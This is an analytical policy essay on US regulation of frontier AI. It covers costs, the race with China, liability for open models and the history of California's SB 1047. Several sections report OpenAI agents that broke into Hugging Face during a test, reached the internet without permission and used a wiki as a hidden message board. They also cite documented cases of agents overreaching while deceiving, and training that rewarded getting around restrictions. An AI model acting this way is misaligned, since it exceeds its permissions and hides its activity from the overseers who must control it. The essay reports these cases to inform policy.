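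Suppose a safety measure would lower the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 10,000. This saves society an expected $100 million a year, but it saves the company's owners only $5 million. If the measure costs $20 million, it is well worth it for society, but owners who care only about money will refuse to pay for it, even if they are perfectly informed and rational. Binding rules are meant to correct this market failure. Larger fines would not correct it, because a company that has already lost everything cannot pay them.

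The gap narrows as companies grow. In this example, the owners of a developer worth $500 billion would expect to lose $500 million a year, which is half the expected harm. The leading developers are worth far more than $50 billion, so the argument is weaker for them than for a small laboratory with a dangerous model. However, much of a technology company's value comes from profits that investors expect it to make later. A disaster would destroy those expectations, so the owners would lose that value but the victims could not collect it.

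The people who run AI companies also have motives other than money. They would be among the victims of a global catastrophe, and several have worried publicly about one for years. This must reduce the gap somewhat, but it does not close it, because an executive can sincerely fear the technology and still build it quickly if they believe a rival would be even more careless.

Insurance is the usual free-market answer. An insurer that may have to pay for a disaster will charge a careless developer more, so the developer pays for the risk every year instead of only after the harm. This works well for car accidents and factory fires, where insurers have long records of claims, but they would have to guess the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers also limit what they will pay. In the example, a $10 billion policy would raise the money available to victims from at most $50 billion to at most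 $60 billion, against $1 trillion in damage. Developers can also go without insurance unless a law requires it, and that law would itself be a binding rule.

### What outsiders can see

Insurers, customers and investors can punish carelessness only if they know about it. In their September letter, the twenty organisations that Americans for Responsible Innovation brought together told senators that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models could do or whether companies kept their own commitments.

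OpenAI's conduct supports much of this complaint. It let METR and Redwood investigate the Hugging Face attack and gave them about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. That was unusually generous. The investigators' account of the agents' motive differed from OpenAI's, which shows the value of outside review. But OpenAI asked them to study only the week from July 7 to July 13, although the activity that led to the attack had begun in May. Its own report left out the instructions it had given the agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, in a separate incident, OpenAI's agents used the wiki as a message board and the company kept quiet about it for weeks.

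Outsiders still uncovered some of what the agents did. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) drew on six independent investigations to report that the agents had used more than ten other undisclosed websites, in ways that did not amount to hacking. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the research laboratory Transluce found that agents, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. The department found no sign of any effect. The investigators could discover this activity because the agents had left traces on the public internet, but they could not have seen anything that stayed inside OpenAI's own network.

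An invited evaluator depends on the company's goodwill. METR let the companies in its February study withdraw silently at any point, and let them remove confidential information without always telling readers. It also admitted leaving out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor important to its conclusions, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. METR stands by its findings, and the companies had no right to approve the final report. But an auditor with a legal right of entry would not have needed to make these concessions.

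The companies could not always see the risk either. The main attack on Hugging Face began on July 8. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until July 20. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April, but the company did not discover it until late July.

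This weakens the case for relying on transparency laws, since a company cannot disclose an event it has not noticed. The failures of 2026 are a better argument for requiring companies to monitor their internal tests and having outsiders check that the monitoring works.

### Whether competition punishes caution

Reports from inside OpenAI suggest that haste contributed to the July attack. More than half a dozen people told the Financial Times that the company had used increasingly aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic in cybersecurity, according to a passage that OODA Loop reproduces. Some said OpenAI had been warned that these methods could lead to a breakaway hacking incident. In September, as Lau and colleagues recount, the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing so that releases would stay on schedule.

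OpenAI's technical report confirms there were warnings, so the evidence for them doesn't rest only on unnamed employees, who may have grievances, or on a newspaper's documents, some of which it can't publish. In May an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm about suspicious activity, and on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The report does not establish that competition was the reason nobody acted, and ordinary misjudgement would look much the same.

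Newport sees the attack as carelessness about a danger the industry already understood. Both sides can use this interpretation. If the danger was foreseeable, a rule could have required precautions, but a court could also find the company negligent under existing law.

Coxon's criticism was more general. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure it operates under, though he did not call it fake. Many senior people evidently feel that pressure too. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were among the employees who signed the July letter asking for government help to pace AI research.

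The best evidence against the premise that competition makes caution impossible is that OpenAI slowed down without a law. In August it delayed its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's own safety framework. In September it paused training. OpenAI's reputation had suffered by then, and customers and legislators were watching.

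However, the delay came after a public embarrassment. The July attack may already have crossed the framework's critical threshold. An expert told Fortune (2026) that it had on a plain reading, although the wording left room for dispute. OpenAI was also rewriting the framework while it decided what to do about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It may have had good reasons to do so, since much of the document dated from 2023. But when a company interprets its own limit and can rewrite it at any time, its rivals have little assurance that it will stay cautious, and so less reason to be cautious themselves.

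### Whether courts act too late

A lawsuit works well when a victim can identify who caused the harm, prove it, and collect from a defendant with enough money. Hugging Face could probably do all of this. A developer that expects to pay for its mistakes will also spend money beforehand to avoid them. The claim that courts act too late is therefore too strong for ordinary breaches, where the damage is small compared with the developer's wealth.

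Public officials can also act before anyone wins a judgment. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI about five weeks after the company admitted responsibility for the attack, and other states asked it to preserve documents. LaCasse reports that Senator Hawley sent the company 16 questions and called its conduct "reckless". Florida went furthest and tried to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If states can win such orders, existing law can prevent harm as well as punish it.

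All these officials were responding to an attack they already knew about, and its victim survived. The premise holds for the disasters that worry safety advocates most. No court can restore lives lost in an epidemic, or extract $1 trillion from a bankrupt company. It may also be impossible to prove which model helped a dead terrorist, particularly if its developer kept poor records.

### When a rule would be worth its cost

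Market failure alone does not justify a rule, because the rule may cost more than the harm it prevents. Return to the illustrative chance of $1 trillion in harm, and suppose that a rule costs $100 million a year. It breaks even if it lowers the yearly probability by 1 in 10,000, since $1 trillion divided by 10,000 is $100 million. With a starting risk of 1 in 1,000, the rule has to remove a tenth of the danger. The answer changes greatly with the starting risk:

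| Yearly chance of $1 trillion in harm | Expected harm per year | Share of the risk that a $100 million rule must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $10 billion | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | All of it |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | Cannot break even |

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% in a decade is roughly 1 in 100 a year if the risk is spread evenly, and the harm he has in mind is far worse than $1 trillion. To someone who shares his view, almost any rule that works at all is worth $100 million a year. To someone who thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000, even a perfect rule wastes $90 million a year. These two people can disagree about the law even if they accept every other premise of the argument.

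The calculation leaves out some important considerations. Most people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy house insurance, and this favours acting early. But besides creating paperwork, a rule may slow innovation and cause the US to lose ground to China. Nobody can observe a change of 1 in 10,000 in the probability of an event that has never happened, so the arithmetic can only show what a person must believe to support a given rule.

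A rule written before a disaster may be aimed at the wrong danger. A licence requirement for releasing models would probably not have covered the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release the research prototype that led it. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced on July 23, mentions the attack as an example of the danger but would not have required the developer to report it. The bill's duty to report incidents would apply only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, and the attack happened during a structured test. The draft was dated July 13, before anyone outside knew of the break-in, and its drafters had imagined a different kind of accident.

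A duty to monitor would have been more likely to work. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases of overreach combined with deception, but none in which agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence. METR therefore thinks routine monitoring could have caught every incident on the list if companies had applied it. At OpenAI, however, the alarm did go off in June, and people let the test continue. A useful rule would have to specify when a test must stop and give someone not responsible for the release schedule the authority to stop it.

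Monitoring would not remove one cause that OpenAI found, which is that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. Such rewards can teach agents to do it again. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers who studied the attack doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. A law can require a company to investigate such faults, but it can't fix them, because nobody has yet invented a training method that would.

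The case for acting before a disaster is therefore strongest for cheap rules aimed at failures that have already occurred, such as unwatched internal tests and incidents that companies don't disclose. Even people who think catastrophe unlikely could support these rules, because they would also prevent ordinary break-ins. Expensive rules would have to reduce the risk much more to be worth their cost. In the illustration, a licensing system that cost $10 billion a year would have to lower the yearly chance of disaster by 1 in 100. That is ten times the starting risk of 1 in 1,000, so the system could not pay for itself even if it eliminated the risk.

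## What would strict rules cost?

Disclosure and audit rules would cost the largest AI developers very little compared with their revenue. Rules become a heavier burden when they delay a release, apply to companies with little money, or stop developers from publishing a model's weights. The light-touch side's warnings about innovation and China are therefore much more persuasive against licensing than against the state laws in force in 2026.

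### What compliance costs

Under Biden's executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that frontier AI developers report to it every quarter. It expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). The US Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations told the department that the figure was much too low. The head of a crypto payments company guessed that the rule would cost each company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Official forecasts of paperwork are unreliable. When Congress's auditors reviewed 200 of them in 2018, they found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

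Rinehart also asked chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours required. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he reports that their estimates for New York's RAISE Act, as drafted in June 2025, ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These are guesses, since the chatbots had no record of how long compliance took anywhere. But Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to choose a method that made it look cheap. Even 2,810 hours at $395 an hour, the highest contractor's rate in his other article, would cost about $1.1 million, or 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million.

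Independent audits cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which favours them, gives loose estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit and $1 million or more for a deeper one. Audits with continuous access to a company's systems could cost several million dollars a year.

The best-documented estimate for large models comes from The Future Society, which itself advocates stricter rules. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) priced the heaviest requirements then under negotiation for the European Union's AI Act. It assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would test each model for at least three months, and added the cost of outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the total was about €820,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, where the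 state laws now begin, the share fell to 0.07%, or about €1.4 million, because the compliance cost rose by about 70% while the investment rose 33-fold.

The Center for Data Innovation produced a much larger estimate for Europe, calculating that the AI Act would cost businesses there €31 billion over five years. It relied on a study that put compliance at 17% of the cost of an AI system. CEPS, the research institute that led the study, objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that the 17% applied only to high-risk uses, which it assumed were a tenth of all systems, and only to companies that had none of the required practices in place. If only a tenth of systems were covered, the total would be nearer €3 billion. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats the 17% as an upper estimate for AI systems in general.

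CEPS acknowledged the burden on small companies. It estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A German industry association has since put the yearly cost of compliance at €300,000, according to The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, an opinion piece against the law. These sums could ruin a start-up that sells one product, but they apply to high-risk uses such as grading students and are of little help in estimating the cost of rules for building frontier models.

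A law's total burden depends more on how many companies it covers than on how many hours each one spends. California's privacy regulator expected risk assessments to take a company 120 hours in the first year, about a third of the Commerce Department's figure. But as many as 52,326 businesses might have to do them, for a total of up to 6.3 million hours, compared with the department's total of 5,000. In *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* (2025), Rinehart again used chatbots, this time to estimate that a bill on automated decisions would cost each company $2 million to $6 million over ten years. The bill was so broad that a state agency warned it might cover Excel workbooks.

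This is awkward for light-touch groups, which would rather regulate uses of AI than the development of models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also raises doubts about lawsuits against developers, warns that relying too much on rules for uses could spread the burden to companies throughout the economy. Light-touch groups can answer that they would mostly apply existing law to those uses, which would add no new paperwork, but this answer no longer holds if legislators decide that existing law has gaps.

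### How thresholds change the burden

Suppose, as an invented example, that complying with a law costs each developer it covers a fixed $2 million a year. A law that covers everyone would impose that cost on small developers too, while one that starts at $500 million in revenue would exempt them.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Share of revenue if the law covers everyone | Share if the law starts at $500 million |
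|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | None |
| $499 million | 0.4% | None |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $100 billion | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Without the threshold, the smallest company would pay 10,000 times as large a share as the largest, but the threshold caps the burden at 0.4%. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that New York's law uses the same $500 million threshold as California's, though it still requires a transparency report from smaller frontier developers. Most AI start-ups only use other developers' models or build applications on them, and the law doesn't cover such companies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

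Revenue is an imperfect measure of danger, because a lab can raise billions from investors and train a very capable model before it sells anything. A compute threshold would cover that lab, but it would also cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, made this objection to Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. He said it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

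The Future Society puts the 2023 cost of the chips, other hardware and electricity for a model trained with 10^25 operations at about €193 million. If that cost halved every two years, it would be about €6 million after ten years, which many start-ups could afford. Sacks's objection therefore holds for a fixed compute threshold used alone. Adding a revenue test, or letting an agency raise the threshold, would meet his objection. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach, with requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance.

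None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model would bring its developer $10 billion a year. The Center for AI Policy's bill gave its judges 60 days to decide on a permit. Sales over that period would be worth about $1.6 billion, roughly 800 times the $2 million for compliance. The developer would not lose all of this, since customers would keep paying for the older model. Customers would also wait longer for a better product, which some might have used for medical research or to repair their own software. A licence can therefore cost far more than a published safety plan, even if the paperwork is the same.

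### What Europe's privacy law did to start-ups

The light-touch side's best evidence about innovation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European and American technology start-ups before and after that date. Relative to the American start-ups, the number of European deals each week fell by 17.6%, and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

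The comparison with the United States removes trends that affected both places, but it can exaggerate the law's effect. If an investor moved $1 million from Berlin to Boston because of the law, Europe's total would fall and America's would rise, so the gap would grow by $2 million. The study also covered only the first months, when companies were least sure what the law meant.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that the law's lasting effect was to reduce both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third. The fall in new apps is too large to dismiss, but apps sell worldwide, so there was no clean group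 of unaffected apps for comparison, and the estimate of lasting harm depends on the model's assumptions. Neither study tried to value the privacy that people gained.

The size of these effects is weak evidence about frontier models. GDPR applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' personal data, even one person with a free app. That person may well give up if compliance requires a lawyer. A company that has spent €2 billion on a model will not abandon it to save the €1.4 million in the Future Society's estimate. The studies are much better evidence against broad rules on AI uses, because those rules would cover the same kind of small business.

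However, investors' dislike of obligations they can't predict could matter for AI rules too. A duty to take "reasonable steps" against catastrophe is at least as vague as anything in GDPR. A start-up that hopes to become a frontier developer may find it harder to raise money if nobody knows what the duty will require once it grows. Clear technical standards would reduce this problem but go out of date sooner.

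### Would the largest companies benefit?

Regulatory capture means that a rule comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. AI rules could do this by imposing fixed costs, which are harder for smaller companies to afford, or by requiring licences, which can delay a newcomer for months. A large company can also persuade legislators to require the tests it already runs, so that only its competitors have to change. Officials may be able to get the technical advice they need only from the companies they regulate.

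GDPR provides some evidence that this happens even when large companies have not asked for the law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside firms that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after the law took effect, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers and tended to keep the big ones, and the market became 17% more concentrated.

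The largest AI developers did not support strict rules from the start, which suggests that such rules do not mainly protect them. California's SB 1047 covered only very expensive models, so it would have left most small companies alone. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it in 2024, as did Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned a smaller rival, supported it.

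Companies became more supportive as the requirements became milder. SB 1047 at one stage included yearly audits and penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum penalties would have been $10 million and then $30 million. SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, requires no audits and limits penalties to $1 million per violation.

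In September 2026, OpenAI backed the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, the first federal audit requirement it had supported, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. By then its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the company may have changed its mind about the danger, or it may have needed to repair its reputation. The bill would also override new state laws on the subjects it covers, which a large developer would probably welcome.

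Other large companies still resist audits. A June 2026 House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would make developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but not smaller ones, hire government-licensed auditors, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NetChoice, which represents Google and Meta, objected that the audits and data sharing could expose "entrepreneurs' trade secrets", as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports.

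This record fits a modest version of the capture argument well, in which large developers resist expensive rules and, once some law looks likely, try to get one that matches what they already do. It contradicts the simple version, in which the giants invented the danger of AI to get rid of competitors. Such a law most threatens challengers that have just crossed its threshold, because they have to meet standards designed around the leaders' methods. Legislators can reduce the risk of capture by publishing the tests, letting any qualified auditor perform them and keeping industry employees from deciding individual cases. A licensing system would be much harder to protect from capture, because its officials decide who may enter the market.

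### Could China overtake the United States?

According to the race argument, America's lead over China is small and valuable. If safety rules slow American developers while Chinese developers continue, China could get the most capable models first, with whatever military and economic advantages they bring. The world would then face the same dangers from models developed under a government that Americans trust less.

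Estimates of the American lead vary because they measure different things. In April, CAISI (2026), the federal testing office, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. It was the most capable Chinese model the office had tested so far. The tests DeepSeek chose had suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's result is more credible because it fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that no outsider could have trained on, although it is an American agency measuring a rival.

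CAISI combined the results the way examiners compare students who have answered questions of different difficulty. On its scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so the American model's odds were about 12 times as high. If the Chinese model had a 50% chance of solving a task, the American one would have about a 93% chance.

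On other measures, China appears to have almost caught up. Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. Gaps this small can still be consistent with a lag of months. On one mathematics test in CAISI's set, the two models scored 96% and 99%, because the test had become too easy to separate them. On CAISI's own test of moving software from one programming language to another, they scored 44% and 78%.

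In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models and cost 40% less. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed. Government testers found the best American models well ahead in hacking. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In another test, the American models took full control of the target program in about 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did. The research group Epoch AI estimates that China has lagged by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14.

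By late November the gap seemed more likely to widen. The Commerce Department had introduced a new rule that month, and American companies were cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a better model's answers, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future*. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that the restrictions on overseas data centres and the blocks on distillation were delaying Chinese flagship models. Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gave a possible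 lag of up to nine months.

Some safety rules would use up more of this lead than others. Suppose America is eight months ahead and China's pace stays the same. Publishing a safety plan while training continues would use almost none of the lead. A 60-day review before each release would bring American products to market two months later, but the delay would not accumulate if developers kept working on the next model. A rule that slowed American progress by 10% would use up 1.2 months of the lead each year, so the lead would last between six and seven years. A complete pause would end it in eight months. The race argument is therefore decisive against a long pause by the United States alone, if one accepts its premises, but weak against disclosure and audits.

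China's pace might not stay the same, however. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America through smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. If much of their progress comes from America, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, because there would be less to copy. Nobody outside the Chinese companies can measure well how much does. The delays in November suggest that the American contribution matters, but they can't show how much of the effect came from distillation and how much from chips.

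Chip controls could therefore offset some of the time that safety rules take. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls to extend the American lead (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*), and it also supports safety legislation. A safety advocate would use part of the added lead for testing, while a light-touch advocate would keep all of it. The controls are also risky because they give China more reason to build its own chip industry and less reason to negotiate about safety.

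Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, national rules have required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to ensure its content reflects "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated material. China's models improved quickly under these rules, so official review before release does not by itself prevent rapid progress. But the rules are mainly about political control, and they exempt research that a company does not offer to the public. A licence for training would regulate the development work itself, and China's experience can't show what that would cost.

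### Who is responsible for an open model?

Open models, whose weights anyone can download, let a hospital keep patients' records on its own computers, let researchers study how the models work, and let a start-up avoid depending on one supplier. The AI Alliance, a nonprofit with more than 190 member organisations, campaigned against New York's RAISE Act, arguing that it would deter open-source work in the state.

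Liability is difficult here because the developer loses control of a model once it is released. Suppose a company publishes a model with safeguards against hacking. A stranger removes them, a second company hosts the altered model, and a criminal uses it to attack a hospital. The original developer can't withdraw the copies, foresee the attack or send a fix that everyone must install. It will probably stop publishing weights if a court makes it pay for everything that later users do. But if the court excuses it completely, the hospital will struggle to collect damages, because nobody can find the stranger and the criminal has no money.

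A negligence rule would fall between these results. The court would ask what the developer knew when it chose to publish, including whether it had tested how easily someone could remove the safeguards. This is fair, because release is a deliberate choice that can't be reversed. Yet the rule may still amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models, since removing safeguards from published weights is usually easy and therefore foreseeable. Senator Hawley's bill would more directly prohibit any release, open or closed, unless the developer was taking part in federal testing and handing over code, training data and weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

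American rules would also leave foreign models in circulation. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launch. In the government tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the whole simulated break-in in one of ten tries. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result applies only to small and poorly protected networks. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open models had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. A ban on American open models might therefore provide only a few months of protection and send hospitals and start-ups to Chinese suppliers. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair software before attackers had the same tools.

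### Can the government make a developer speak?

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship, and companies share some of that protection. In *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed the government to require disclosure of factual and uncontroversial information about a service if the duty was not unduly burdensome. Judges are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

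Two decisions from 2024 show how this could affect AI laws. A federal appeals court upheld a block on the part of a California law that required online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. It treated the assessments as compelled speech even though companies would give them to the state rather than publish them. A month later, the same court sided with the social network X in its challenge to another California law, which required platforms to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation.

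An AI developer could argue that a compulsory report on catastrophic risk also forces it to take a position on a disputed question. The argument is plausible if the developer must say how likely a model is to escape human control, since experts disagree enormously about that, but weak if it must report that a model entered another company's servers on a certain date. The 2024 cases also concerned companies' judgements about other people's speech, while a test of whether a model can break into a network concerns what a product does. Companies that sell shares to the public already have to describe their business risks, which takes a good deal of judgement.

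Will Duffield's objection that licensing bans speech in advance holds only if publishing a model is speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that no person wrote and hardly anyone can read, so the comparison is imperfect. Even if judges accepted it, the government could defend a narrow restriction by showing that it served an important interest unrelated to the ideas expressed, such as preventing cyberattacks. A law requiring permits for every large model would be harder to defend this way than one limited to models that had failed a specific test.

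## What have the states passed, and who shaped the laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make the largest AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. None of these laws imposes a general duty to prevent a catastrophe. California's legislature passed a bill with such a duty, SB 1047, in 2024, but much of the industry lobbied against it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill's supporters then pushed for disclosure laws instead, and in 2026 they won compulsory audits in Illinois.

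### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, according to *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing to train. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but the dollar figure would have changed only with inflation unless legislators amended it. As computing became cheaper, the dollar test would have kept start-ups exempt, but it would also have let a company train an equally dangerous model for $90 million with no duties under the bill.

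The duties began before training. A developer had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that set out its tests and the conditions for a shutdown. It had to publish the plan, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, not copies of an open model that others had downloaded.

Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm included mass casualties from a biological weapon and at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, the developer could not release it or use it internally, except to train and evaluate it.

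These rules were based on a duty of reasonable care. A court would have considered how good the developer's plan was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the plans of rivals with similarly powerful models. Only the attorney general could sue over a breach. The penalties of 10% and 30% of a model's computing cost applied when a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, and the bill did not cap them.

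The bill would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A senior executive would have had to sign a yearly statement of compliance. Companies that rented out very large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model.

### How industry changed the bill

The June 2024 version of the bill was stricter. It would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk, and to send yearly certifications to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. From 2028 developers would also have needed a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. That requirement would have worked much like a licence issued by private firms, though the committee's analysts said it was not a licensing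 regime.

In August, Wiener amended the bill to remove the Frontier Model Division and replace criminal penalties for lying to the state with civil ones, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). The amendments also replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases. Audits would start two years earlier, but a bad audit alone would no longer block a release. The amendments set a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning, so that people who adapted an open model for less would not become responsible for it as developers.

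Wiener said the changes addressed core concerns from industry leaders and the needs of the open-source community. Anthropic had the clearest influence. It had offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it, and it told Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version (Anthropic, 2024). Nathan Calvin, then at the Action Fund, said the changes came out of talks with industry, academics and open-source developers. He called the bill "light-touch, common-sense legislation" in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

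Google opposed the bill, saying it would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI, and more than 130 start-up founders signed a letter with the start-up investor Y Combinator criticising the bill's vague language, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Andreessen Horowitz wrote to Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called it premature and said it would duplicate federal efforts. That objection now looks weak, because Congress still had no binding law for frontier models more than two years later.

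Prominent Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California or not release models there. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged that the bill had become clearer and more flexible, but still saw substantial problems with its basic design. Their opposition gave Newsom support within his party for a veto.

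### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message of September 29, 2024, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to a large model's most basic functions. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

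He rejected two of the light-touch side's claims, that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in national security risks from AI. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe, and thought a California-only law might be justified if Congress did not act.

Supporters found the explanation hard to believe. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, pointed out that Newsom had worried only weeks earlier about the bill's chilling effect, and was now complaining that it didn't cover small developers. He suspected that lobbying, concern for the industry or presidential ambitions had mattered more. He also disputed Newsom's preference for regulating uses, because once people have copies of a capable general-purpose model, the developer can't control how they use it.

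SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, supports part of this suspicion. It uses the same compute threshold as the vetoed bill and exempts smaller companies from its main duties, so it is no better at covering small, dangerous models. If leaving out those models had been the decisive problem in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. His demand for evidence is easier to believe, because he appointed a group of experts after the veto and Wiener based the next bill on their report.

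### What survived

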